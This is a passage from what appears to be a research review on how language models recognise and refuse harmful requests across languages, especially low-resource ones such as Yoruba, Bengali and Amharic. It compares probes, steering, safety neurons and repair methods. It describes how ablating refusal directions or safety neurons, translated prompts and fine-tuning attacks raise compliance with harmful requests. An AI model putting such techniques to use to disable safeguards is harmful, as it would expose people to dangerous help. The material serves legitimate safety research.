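Steering tests causation directly, but it can produce refusals without any detection of harm. On IndoSafety, Aziz and colleagues compared their gate, which adds the steering direction only when a classifier flags a prompt as harmful, with a version that added it to every harmful prompt. Without the classifier, refusal rates were 71.5 per cent in Qwen, 92.7 in Gemma and 62.4 in Llama, 2 to 4 points higher than with it.

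The number of directions also matters a little. When Aziz and colleagues gave their classifier ten directions from high-resource languages instead of one, its average F1 in the low-resource languages rose from 0.776 to 0.810. A study that uses only one direction may therefore slightly underestimate what the activations contain.

### How the layer affects comparisons between languages

Researchers choose which layer to read in different ways.

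| Study | Model | Layer | Depth (%) | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 32 | 31 | Largest effect on refusal in high-resource languages |
| Aziz and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 20 of 42 | 48 | Same |
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 15 of 28 | 54 | Same |
| Oppong and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 | 50 | Middle-to-late layer, based on earlier work |
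| Oppong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 16 of 28 | 57 | Same |
| Balani and Panda, easy prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 of 28 | 46 | Best AUROC in English |
| Balani and Panda, hard prompts | Qwen2.5-7B | 23 of 28 | 82 | Same |
| Balani and Panda, easy prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B | 3 of 32 | 9 | Same |
| Balani and Panda, hard prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B | 20 of 32 | 63 | Same |

Choosing the layer with the largest effect on refusal can miss a representation of harm that is clearest at another layer. All these methods also favour English or other high-resource languages, and the best layer for English may not be the best for Bashkir.

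Ivanova's results suggest that this can happen. She compared the directions at layer 30, but the similarity to English peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. If the Bashkir peak is real, the model may represent the harm in a form it could use for refusal, but too late to affect the reply. Slow processing of unfamiliar languages cannot be the whole explanation, since the Tajik peak comes early. Steering with the Bashkir difference from layers 35 to 40 would show whether the late signal can still cause refusals.

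Oppong and colleagues measured every model at layer 16 for their main comparison, which could have made the languages seem less connected than they are. This is unlikely to be the main problem in Qwen, because layer 16 is next to the layer that Aziz and colleagues found most effective and within the range where Wang and colleagues found the refusal directions of different languages most alike. In Llama, those two groups found the best layers earlier, at 10 and around 12 respectively, yet Oppong and colleagues found the most sharing in Llama, for Swahili.

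The choice of layer could change the conclusion about whether localised wording weakens the signal. In Llama, localised Swahili questions scored slightly higher than literal ones along the English direction at layer 16, but lower in later layers.

Balani and Panda attribute the fall in AUROC from easy to hard prompts to the prompts themselves, but they read the two sets at different layers, so the layer may also have contributed. In Qwen, they read the hard prompts at layer 23, and *Minionese* reports that the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts fades in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. If it also fades for Amharic, an earlier layer might have given a better result. The layer probably does not explain the whole fall, because Amharic did just as badly in Aya at layer 20 of 32. Reading both sets at every layer would show how much of the fall comes from the choice of layer.

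The choice of layers does support Balani and Panda in another way. On the easy prompts, the probe did best at Aya's third layer, scoring 1.000 in English and 0.983 in Swahili. A model has done little processing by then, so the probe was probably using simple cues in the wording. Balani and Panda suggest that the hard prompts need later layers because recognising harm takes more computation than detecting a surface cue.

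### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, activations grouped prompts by harm at the last token of the request, but not at the neighbouring positions the researchers checked. At the last template token, the activations mainly reflected the reply the model was about to give.

Researchers who look only at the later token might mistake a failure to refuse for a failure to recognise harm. For example, a model might recognise the harm in an Amharic request but still be about to answer it.

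Most of the multilingual studies use the later token. Balani and Panda's English-trained probe reads the last template token, where it may partly detect preparation for a refusal, although they write that it targets harmfulness because it reads the prompt and not the response. Its near-random result on hard Amharic prompts could mean that Qwen recognises harm poorly in Amharic, but it could also mean that Qwen seldom prepares to refuse in that language. They also cite a finding that safety-relevant information can appear at earlier tokens and disappear before the last one.

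*Minionese* is one of the few papers to compare the two positions across languages. It measures a harm signal at the end of the request and a refusal signal at the end of the template. If refusal followed recognition, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal. This was true in Qwen (r = 0.53), but the correlation was negative in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79). In some of the models, Yoruba and Zulu, the two languages in which probes at the last template token came close to chance, had an unusually strong harm signal relative to their refusal signal. Information about harm may therefore be present at the end of the request but fail to reach the later tokens. The evidence is only suggestive, since a strong harm signal does not necessarily separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

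The choice of template token also matters. Llama's template adds five tokens after the request, and Wang and colleagues found that directions from the first and last worked best. The control vector that left Llama's refusals at 100 per cent came from layer 12, where the languages were most alike, but from a different token position.

Reading the last token of the request also has a disadvantage, because that token varies between languages. An English request often ends with the object of the sentence, such as the name of a weapon, whereas an Amharic or Hindi request usually ends with a verb. In a language that the tokeniser splits heavily, the last token may be only a fragment of a word. A probe at this position would also read the final punctuation mark, which revealed which dataset a request came from in Llorente-Saguer's test. The template tokens avoid these problems but mix information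 about harm with information about the coming reply, so a study needs to probe both positions.

The mix of topics in a test set can also matter. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A model could therefore seem to represent harm differently in a language whose test set has more questions about privacy and fewer about weapons.

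### The minimum set of measurements

To tell weak recognition from failed action in a given language, a study would need at least five measurements on the same model and prompts:

1. **Comprehension.** The model states the goal of each request, so that researchers can separate misunderstood requests from understood ones. The harmful and harmless prompts should be closely matched, and a classifier that sees only the words should fail to separate them.
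2. **Two kinds of probe.** One comes from the language itself and the other from English. Researchers test both on new prompts, at every layer, at the end of the request and at the end of the template.
3. **The full distribution of scores.** The averages and spreads for harmful and harmless prompts along the English direction show whether the scores have shifted together or moved closer to each other.
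4. **Equal steering.** Harmful and harmless prompts receive the same addition, and a random direction of the same size serves as a control.
5. **The type of reply.** Judges separate refusals from harmful help and from unusable text, before and after steering.

The last item matters because a harmless answer is often not a refusal. Nawal and colleagues sorted the non-harmful answers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Genuine refusals made up 70.1 per cent of these answers in English but 23.3 per cent in Lao, where another 71.2 per cent were unusable. Simple coherence checks can miss such failures. *Minionese* checked for replies that were very short, in the wrong language or full of invalid characters, and excluded the very few it found, but a fluent reply that misses the point of the request would pass these checks.

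The main combinations of results would point to different faults.

| Probe from the language itself | Probe from English | Effect of equal steering | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at every layer and both positions | Fails | Refusals rise equally for harmful and harmless prompts | Weak recognition |
| Works | Works | Refusals rise much more for harmful prompts | Failed action |
| Works | Fails | Refusals rise equally | Harm represented apart from the English direction |
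| Works only at the end of the request | Works only there | Depends on where researchers add the direction | Harm recognised but not carried forward |

Researchers would have to make this diagnosis separately for each language, because averages can hide different faults in the same model. Among the harmful prompts that Qwen still did not refuse with Aziz and colleagues' gate in place, the classifier had missed 89 per cent in Burmese but only 23 per cent in Amharic. Most of the Amharic failures came after the gate had added the direction.

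## Whether the same neurons, features and weights produce refusal in every language

Removing the English refusal direction stops refusals in many languages, but this does not show which parts of the network produce the refusal signal in each language. Different groups of neurons could write to that direction for English and Bengali prompts. Safety training in English might then strengthen the English group but leave the Bengali group weak.

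*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that when further training in one language destroys a model's safeguards, those in other languages fail too. This was an early sign that refusal depends on the same parts of the model across languages. The finding cannot explain why a model never refused reliably in Yoruba, because a model can only lose refusals it already has.

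### Safety neurons shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the individual neurons behind refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They define a neuron as one row or column of the weight matrices in an attention step, and leave out the MLPs. To measure a neuron's importance, they switched it off and recorded how far the model's output vector moved, averaged over many prompts:

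importance of N = average of ‖output(x) − output without N(x)‖

For each language and layer, the study defines safety neurons as the 3 per cent of neurons that mattered most on 802 harmful requests, excluding any that were also in the top 3 per cent on 1,000 harmless tasks. Bengali's shared safety neurons are those that are also safety neurons for English. Shared neurons make up less than 0.3 per cent of the total.

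The researchers tested English and six languages they group as "non-high-resource": Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. The table shows how much the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose, in percentage points, when the researchers switched neurons off.

| Model | Test | Random neurons | All safety neurons | Shared neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench, translated | −0.2 | 25.9 | 9.5 |
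| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 2.7 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench, translated | 1.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiJail | 2.8 | 36.0 | 5.7 |

Switching off random neurons did little, so the safety neurons do help produce refusals. On average, switching off only the shared neurons had just over a third of the effect of switching off all safety neurons in Qwen, and about a sixth in Llama. The last column leaves out English, but one language in seven could hardly account for so large a difference. These averages do not support Zhang and colleagues' description of the two effects as comparable, or their conclusion that refusal in the other languages depends on an English core. The rest of the effect must come from neurons outside the English list, or from switching off shared and unshared neurons together.

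Zhang and colleagues also report that languages with more safety neurons have fewer failures, and blame the failures on a scarcity of these neurons. Their overlap figures are hard to reconcile with this. Of the neurons that mattered for harmless tasks, 94.7 per cent also mattered for harmful requests in English, compared with 91.0 per cent in Bengali. If both lists contain 3 per cent of the neurons, the share left after crossing out is

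English: 3% × (1 − 0.947) = 0.16%

Bengali: 3% × (1 − 0.910) = 0.27%

By this calculation Bengali has more safety neurons than English, although models refuse far less often in Bengali.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* looked for safety neurons in the MLPs instead, choosing those that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It compared languages by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of safety neurons two languages share divided by the number found in either language. High-resource languages shared many safety neurons with one another. Low-resource languages shared fewer, both with high-resource languages and with one another. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful replies in several languages, but by very different amounts.

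This fits the idea that sharing weakens as data decreases, but weaker responses from the same neurons could produce the same pattern. One of the two selection rules requires a neuron's average responses to harmful and harmless prompts to differ by more than one standard deviation. Suppose the same 1,000 neurons respond to harm in English and Bengali, and all of them pass in English, but only 300 pass in Bengali because the responses are weaker. The Jaccard overlap would be 0.3, even though all 1,000 neurons respond to harm in both languages.

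### Features for harm and for language

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also break activations down into features. The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector h from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Nearly all the coefficients a are zero for any one prompt. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), researchers hope that each feature responds to one interpretable condition, which they can check by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

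Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, applied this method to every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their dictionary for Llama has 32,768 features per layer, of which about 64 are active at a time. They translated risky questions about technology from English into Chinese, German, Russian, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Hindi, none of which is a very low-resource language. For each language and layer, they picked three sets of five features at the end of the prompt: those that best predicted a harmful reply, those that best predicted a harmless one, and those that best identified the language.

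Their "harm features" therefore predict what the model is about to do, not whether the request is harmful, so the study is more informative about how the model acts than about whether it recognises harm.

Two languages that share one of their five features have a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or 0.11, and two that share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. In the last third of Llama's layers, no pair of languages exceeded 0.08 for harm features. In Qwen, Arabic and Russian reached 0.52. English overlapped little with the other languages in the late layers of all three models, by at most 0.03 in Llama, 0.13 in Qwen and 0.04 in Gemma. Two languages would reach 0.03 in Llama by sharing a single feature in three of its last ten layers.

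This is surprising, because Wang and colleagues stopped refusals in many languages by removing a direction computed from English. Both results can be right, because a refusal direction may combine many features, and the five best predictors are a small sample of them. The autoencoders were also probably trained mostly on English text, so they could represent English requests with finer features than Hindi ones.

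Llama and Gemma shared more features across languages in their middle layers. In Gemma, the features that predict harmless replies had an overlap of 0.43 between German and Chinese. But features predicted the reply best in the late layers, where fewer were shared. This may be because the models process the meaning of a request in a form shared across languages, then prepare the reply in a way that depends more on the language.

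Some features for harmful replies also point in nearly the same direction as features for the language, which Upadhyaya and Sikdar call entanglement. They measured it as each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any language feature. In the late layers, this averaged 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. Intervening on an entangled feature should therefore affect both the language and the safety of the reply. To test this, they set five harm features to zero at one layer while the model wrote the first 100 tokens of its replies in Hindi.

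| Model | Cosine between harm and language features | Harmful replies before (%) | Harmful replies after (%) | Fully fluent replies after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 27.2 | 8.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 50.9 | 19.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 95.4 |

Llama and Qwen wrote much less of their replies in Hindi after the change, while Gemma mostly continued to reply in Hindi. The judges counted incoherent replies as harmless, so incoherence may explain part of the improvement in Llama and Qwen.

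The clearest case of entanglement came when researchers replaced Vietnamese safety features in Qwen with Chinese ones. Harmful replies fell only from 19.6 to 15.6 per cent, but the share of lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points. When the researchers chose safety features almost at right angles to the language features, Qwen continued to write in Vietnamese and harmful replies fell to 17.2 per cent. Part of the effect of adding an English refusal direction to prompts in Yoruba or Tajik might likewise come from pushing the model towards English, in which it refuses more readily.

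Upadhyaya and Sikdar also conclude that in Llama and Qwen the features for harmless replies depend more on the language than those for harmful ones, which would make refusal harder to transfer. But their measurements suggest the opposite in the late layers, where the harm features' entanglement with language rises further above its average across layers than the harmless features' entanglement does. In Llama, the harmless features' entanglement falls slightly below its average in these layers.

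### Experts in a model for Indic languages

Mixture-of-experts models make it easier to see which parts of a network handle a prompt. They replace the single MLP in a layer with many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Sarvam-30B, which Kompella and Mahajan used to separate harm from refusal, has 128 experts in every layer except the first and sends each token to six of them.

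The ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful were identified separately for each language and layer. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indic language, an average Jaccard overlap of 0.43. By the last layer, it shared at most two, and the average overlap of 0.03 was no higher than chance. Overlap also peaked in the middle layers and collapsed by the end in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. That model complied with 28 per cent of harmful prompts in Indic languages and 7 per cent of those in English.

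A probe could identify the prompt's language with 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 1, 40 per cent at layer 11 and 96 per cent at the last layer. Guessing would score 17 per cent. The model therefore retains relatively little information about the prompt's language at layer 11, where languages share the most harm-related experts and their harm directions are nearly parallel.

Kompella and Mahajan suggest that the separate experts at the end of the model could explain why refusal fails in one language and not another, but the correlations cannot establish this. If a prompt's harmfulness hardly affects routing in the last layer, the ten highest correlations there will be mostly noise, and even two samples of English prompts might share few experts. Comparing two halves of the English prompts would test this.

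Other experiments on Sarvam-30B suggest that no small component produces refusal on its own. Editing or removing the few attention heads most closely associated with refusal changed almost nothing, whereas halving the output of the whole last attention step had restored many refusals. Adding the harm direction only once, at layer 10, made a refusal word more likely in the layers just above, but the effect disappeared by the output. The model refused only when the researchers added the direction for every token it wrote. In this model, recognising harm seems to lead to refusal through the reasoning written before the answer, so a model that answers immediately may work differently.

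### What a repair can reveal about the fault

Repairs can also test these accounts, because a limited repair works only if the parts it leaves unchanged already work. If a simple mapping from Bengali activations to English ones makes a model refuse harmful Bengali requests and still answer harmless ones, the Bengali activations must already have distinguished the two kinds of request, and the rest of the model must have been able to refuse in Bengali. The fault would then be a poor connection between recognition and refusal. If no mapping works, and the model improves only after training on new Bengali data, recognition was probably missing or too weak.

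However, successful training does not prove that diagnosis, because refusals rise whether training strengthens an existing connection or builds an ability the model lacked. The training that widened the margin between harmful and harmless prompts is ambiguous in the same way. A failed mapping is not conclusive either, since the model may encode the harm in a form that a simple mapping cannot use.

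Sparse weight editing comes closest to a pure mapping. It changes only the weights that feed the MLP safety neurons, and it finds the change Δ in a single calculation that minimises

‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖SΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

X contains the activations for harmful prompts in low-resource languages, and S contains those for harmless prompts. D is the difference between the safety neurons' responses to the low-resource prompts and their responses to harmful English ones. The first term closes that gap, the second penalises any effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the edit small. The numbers γ and λ balance the three terms.

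The edit can only use distinctions that the activations already contain. If harmful and harmless Bengali prompts produced the same activations, no Δ could satisfy both of the first two terms. The correction is also simple. In Llama-3.2-1B, an edit limited to four independent directions reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 28.3 to 15.4 per cent, and a limit of 512 did no better.

The next table gives the percentage of 313 harmful prompts that led to an unsafe reply from Qwen2.5-7B. It compares the edit with *MPO*, which trains the model on multilingual safety data.

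| Repair | English | Thai | Hebrew | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 8.6 | 15.3 | 31.3 |
| Weight editing | 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 19.2 |
| MPO | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| MPO, then weight editing | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The edit removed about four fifths of the failures in English, half in Hebrew and two fifths in Bengali, where training removed three quarters. Some of the Bengali failures therefore seem to have come from a poor connection, while many others needed more than a mapping to fix. But in the two Llama-3.2 models, the edit slightly increased unsafe replies in Hebrew, from 34.8 to 36.7 per cent in the smaller model and from 12.5 to 14.7 per cent in the larger.

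The researchers did not measure how often the edited models refuse harmless requests. They tested general ability with mathematics and knowledge questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's scores hardly changed. But such questions seldom sound dangerous, so these tests could miss a model that had begun to refuse every Bengali question about medicines or weapons. The results therefore show that a mapping can produce Bengali refusals, but not that it makes the model refuse only harmful requests.

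### Training languages to agree

In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a consistency requirement to ordinary English safety training. The English training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, on 2,835 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. For the consistency requirement, the researchers translated the prompts, but not the answers, into nine other languages.

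For each prompt, they took the final-layer vector at the last token in all ten languages, passed it through a learned linear projection and scaled it to length one. They then calculated the singular values of the ten vectors, which measure how much of the set lies along each of several perpendicular directions. For two languages whose vectors meet at an angle θ of up to 90 degrees, these are

σ₁ = √(1 + cos θ) and σ₂ = √(1 − cos θ)

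Perpendicular vectors give 1 and 1, while identical vectors give 1.41 and 0. Training minimises

loss = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ sets how sharply the loss favours the largest value. The loss is lowest when the vectors for all ten languages lie along one line, so the model learns to represent a Swahili request much as it represents the English original.

The table shows the percentage of MultiJail prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered unsafely. Thai and Javanese were not among the ten training languages.

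| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Thai | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 33.0 | 30.8 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| DPO in English | 2.9 | 17.8 | 25.1 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| DPO with consistency | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

English training alone removed nearly half of the Bengali failures but less than a fifth of the Swahili ones. This difference is hard to explain if both languages activate the English refusal mechanism equally well. Adding the consistency requirement almost eliminated failures in both languages, although the model was never trained on refusals in either.

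The model learned to refuse in Swahili from English answers, which supports the view that its refusal machinery was intact and only needed the right input. The result does not show whether the model recognised the harm before this training. The researchers updated all the weights, and thousands of translated prompts could have taught Qwen what harmful requests look like in Swahili. Bu and colleagues found that English DPO by itself did not bring the languages' representations closer together, whereas the consistency loss made them almost uniformly similar, so much of that similarity came from the training.

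The gains look larger on a second test, which uses 180 prompts from the same source as the training data. Qwen's safety rate in Kurdish rose from 12 to 97 per cent, compared with 17 per cent after English DPO. But scores on this test seem to depend on more than harm. Qwen trained with MPO scored only 4.4 per cent for safety in Swahili, yet it gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the Swahili prompts in MultiJail. The judge is also instructed to reward answers that follow the user's request, so garbled replies may account for many of the low scores.

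Bu and colleagues' main results do not include how often the models refused harmless requests. The training prompts came from a safety dataset, so pulling Kurdish prompts towards their English counterparts could have made the model treat Kurdish itself as a sign of danger. The multilingual knowledge test would not reveal this, because it has no questions in Kurdish, Pashto or Urdu. In the languages it covers, Qwen's average score fell from 55.2 to 52.7 per cent and Gemma's rose from 49.3 to 54.6. Applying the consistency loss to Qwen's middle layers preserved multilingual knowledge better than applying it to the final layer, but improved safety less.

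### Training only the safety neurons

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair their models by training only the English safety neurons, about 0.5 per cent of the weights, on the 802 harmful requests and their refusals in English and in translation. They also varied the training data and which neurons they trained. The table gives the average percentage of translated AdvBench requests that each model fulfilled.

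| Weights trained | Languages in the data | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8 | 15.6 | 30.2 |
| English safety neurons | English | 42.9 | 12.2 | 7.2 |
| Random neurons, same number | English and others | 1.5 | 9.6 | 5.2 |
| English safety neurons | English and others | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| All weights | English and others | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Training the safety neurons worked best, but training random neurons also reduced Llama's failures from 30.2 to 5.2 per cent, an effect Zhang and colleagues call marginal. A model can evidently learn to refuse using neurons that previously had little to do with refusal, so the success of training the safety neurons does not show that they had caused the failures. The number of neurons shared with English also rose during training, which is direct evidence that training can create shared neurons rather than reveal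 existing ones.

The effect of more refusal training in English differed widely between models. In Llama it removed three quarters of the failures, which suggests that the model's recognition of harmful requests was intact. In Gemma the same data made the model much less safe, which neither a recognition failure nor an action failure would predict. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 12 European languages, also found that models trained to refuse only in English were not reliably safe in the others, even for the same categories of harm.

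The most informative of these experiments left Bengali out of the training data. Llama originally fulfilled 66 and 73 per cent of harmful Bengali requests on the two tests. After training on the other languages, it fulfilled 13 and 15 per cent, and when the data included Bengali, 1 and 6 per cent. Training without Bengali is unlikely to have taught Llama to understand Bengali requests, so it must already have recognised the harm in many of the requests it used to answer. Nepali, a related language that remained in the training data, may have helped. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* found that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Leaving out Yoruba, which has no close relative among the languages Zhang and colleagues used, would be a harder test.

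## Whether the gap closes as models grow

Most experiments on how models recognise harm across languages used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Commercial models, many of them probably far larger, are much better at resisting harmful requests that have simply been translated, but growth alone may not close the gap. A larger model could share more concepts between languages without representing harm more consistently, and it could represent harm more consistently without refusing more often. There is fairly good evidence that larger models share more ordinary concepts between languages, but little evidence that they represent harm more consistently, and the evidence on whether they refuse more often is mixed.

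### Shared concepts in a larger model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. When the researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These activated a concept of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question.

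To measure feature sharing more generally, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, and listed the features that were active anywhere in each version. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between versions, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was highest in the middle layers. Haiku showed more overlap than the smaller model, especially between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, pairs that do not share a script.

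That last result is encouraging for languages such as Amharic and Burmese, which have their own scripts. But English, French and Chinese all have plentiful text, so the test provides little evidence about languages that lack it. It also compares only two models, which may differ in their training data as well as their size. And the paragraphs were ordinary text, so the overlap could have doubled without any change in how the models represent harmful requests.

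Recognising a harmful request does not guarantee that a model will refuse it immediately, even in English, the language with the most safety training. Anthropic traced an English jailbreak in which Haiku recognised a request for dangerous information well before it refused. Features that promote grammatical coherence kept the reply going to the end of its sentence, and the model declined only after that.

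### Size and data in small models

Researchers can control the training data much more closely in small models. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90 to 20 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other four languages. They then fitted cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with interpretable features that can each contribute to several later layers.

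For each feature, let p be the share of its activity that falls in a given language. The multilingual score is

score = −Σ p log p / log 5

summed over the five languages. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to two languages scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B had the same pattern, and so did a model the researchers trained without any English. The exception was a four-layer model with 68.5 million parameters, in which all the layers scored about the same. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern needs a minimum model size. However, the four-layer model also has hardly any middle layers and learned from short stories instead of web text, so size, depth and data all differed. The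 study is also better evidence for a threshold than for steady growth with size, since the pattern was already present at 178 million parameters.

The models performed unevenly across languages despite sharing middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues traced failures outside English to weak features in the late layers, weak groups of features in the middle layers, and the way the tokeniser splits words. In Arabic, the layers up to the third, about a quarter of a 12-layer model, mostly reassembled words from fragments. If reassembly takes a similar number of layers in a larger model, a greater share of the network would be left to work out what the request means. Size might therefore help most in languages such as Telugu and Amharic, whose words break into many tokens.

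Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, asked whether languages need to share a model at all. Researchers had already found in the 2010s that a rotation could map one language's word vectors roughly onto another's. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues trained separate BERT models on different languages and aligned their representations with a linear map. BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole passage instead of predicting the next word. Researchers later found that languages occupy overlapping regions inside encoders trained on many languages together.

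Zhou and colleagues extended this to models that generate text. Each model had learned only one language, from its own texts and with its own vocabulary. They gave two models translations of the same sentences and compared how the models represented them, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA runs from 0 to 1 and is high when sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Across 36 pairs of languages, the average was 0.78 for matching translations and 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences.

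Similarity rose steadily as the training text for each language grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. Model size also grew, from 39 million parameters for the two smaller amounts of text to 125 million for the two larger ones. But similarity rose even from 5 to 10 megabytes and from 100 to 1,000, where model size stayed the same, so adding text was enough to increase it.

The evidence that size helps is weaker. Zhou and colleagues also compared five models of about a billion parameters from different research groups. Their average similarity was 0.71, slightly below that of the 125-million-parameter models. The larger models differed in design and in the languages they covered, so the result does not show that size is harmful, but it gives little reason to think that size helps.

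When the English model was paired with models for Tagalog, Swahili, Uzbek and Amharic, matching translations scored 0.39 to 0.58 higher than shuffled ones, compared with 0.59 for English with Chinese and 0.62 for English with French. All of these models learned from about the same amount of text (1,000 megabytes), after an adjustment for how much information each language packs into a given amount of text. Nothing about Swahili or Amharic seems to prevent a model from organising meaning much as it does in English. This supports the view that the main obstacle is a shortage of text, which adding parameters does not fix.

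### Similar structure and different directions

High CKA does not mean that an English harmfulness direction will work in another language, because CKA ignores rotation. In the invented model with two numbers per token, the average harmful English prompt differs from the average harmless one by (3, 4). Suppose another language has the same arrangement of prompts, rotated by 90 degrees, so that its difference is (−4, 3). Every distance between prompts is the same as in English, and CKA would be exactly 1. But the score of that difference along the English direction is

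(−4, 3) · (0.6, 0.8) = −2.4 + 2.4 = 0

so the English direction would not separate the averages at all.

The same thing happened in the real models. When Zhou and colleagues searched one model for the translation of a sentence in another, they found the right one 0.2 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time after fitting a rotation on other sentences. The rotation also transferred facts. When they replaced the German model's activation for one country with the rotated English activation for another, the second country's capital became a more likely answer in 85 per cent of cases.

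A single multilingual model uses the same weights for every language, which probably leads it to represent them along common directions. Anthropic's measure is more relevant to refusal because it counts features shared by both languages, and each feature has a fixed direction. The CKA results are better evidence that the information exists in some form. They are consistent with a model representing harm in Tajik along a direction that the English refusal mechanism does not use.

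### Harmful requests in Yoruba at two sizes

Training a probe on English and applying it to Yoruba or Amharic at every size in one model family would directly test whether larger models share more of their representation of harm across languages. Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and *Minionese* each tested only one size per family, so their results can't show a trend. Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction from models of several sizes, and compliance rose in all of them. A shared refusal direction therefore does not seem to require an especially large model, at least within that range. How strongly a Yoruba request registers along that direction could still change with size.

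Two studies allow a rough comparison of behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, and Ivanova tested Qwen2.5-14B. Both used PolyRefuse and the WildGuard classifier.

| Model | English compliance (%) | Yoruba compliance (%) | Difference (points) | Ratio | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 74.0 | 64.4 | 7.7 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.9 | 61.5 | 56.6 | 12.6 | 1.95 |

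The gap between the Yoruba and English compliance rates shrank by about 8 percentage points, but their ratio grew because compliance fell by half in English and by only a sixth in Yoruba.

The last column uses the earlier bell-curve example, in which scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the model refuses any prompt that scores above a threshold. The distance between the average harmful English prompt and the average harmful Yoruba prompt is then

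7B: Φ⁻¹(0.740) − Φ⁻¹(0.096) = 0.643 + 1.305 = 1.95

14B: Φ⁻¹(0.615) − Φ⁻¹(0.049) = 0.292 + 1.655 = 1.95

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve back into a position on it. In this model, doubling the size did not bring the languages any closer together. Both averages moved up by 0.35 relative to the threshold, as they would if the larger model were simply readier to refuse. In that case it should also refuse more harmless prompts, but neither study reports those refusals. The exact match is partly luck, since the Yoruba figure for the larger model has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

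Much of the problem remains at 14 billion parameters, since Ivanova's model still complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests in Tajik. There is no matching figure for the 7-billion-parameter model, so this result cannot show whether the problem shrinks as models grow. The silhouette scores for Yoruba cannot show this either, because the two studies measured them at different depths.

### Unsafe replies from larger and smaller models

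Atil and colleagues included two sizes each of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 in their tests, with the same 200 requests and the same judge for all four. The next table compares the share of unsafe replies in English with the average for their three low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

| Model | English (%) | Low-resource average (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 49.7 | 43.7 |
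| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.5 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5 | 36.3 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 30.2 | 28.2 |

The gap was 17 points narrower in the larger Llama model, but 7.5 of those points came from that model being less safe in English. In Telugu, a ninefold increase in size reduced unsafe replies only from 50.0 to 49.5 per cent.

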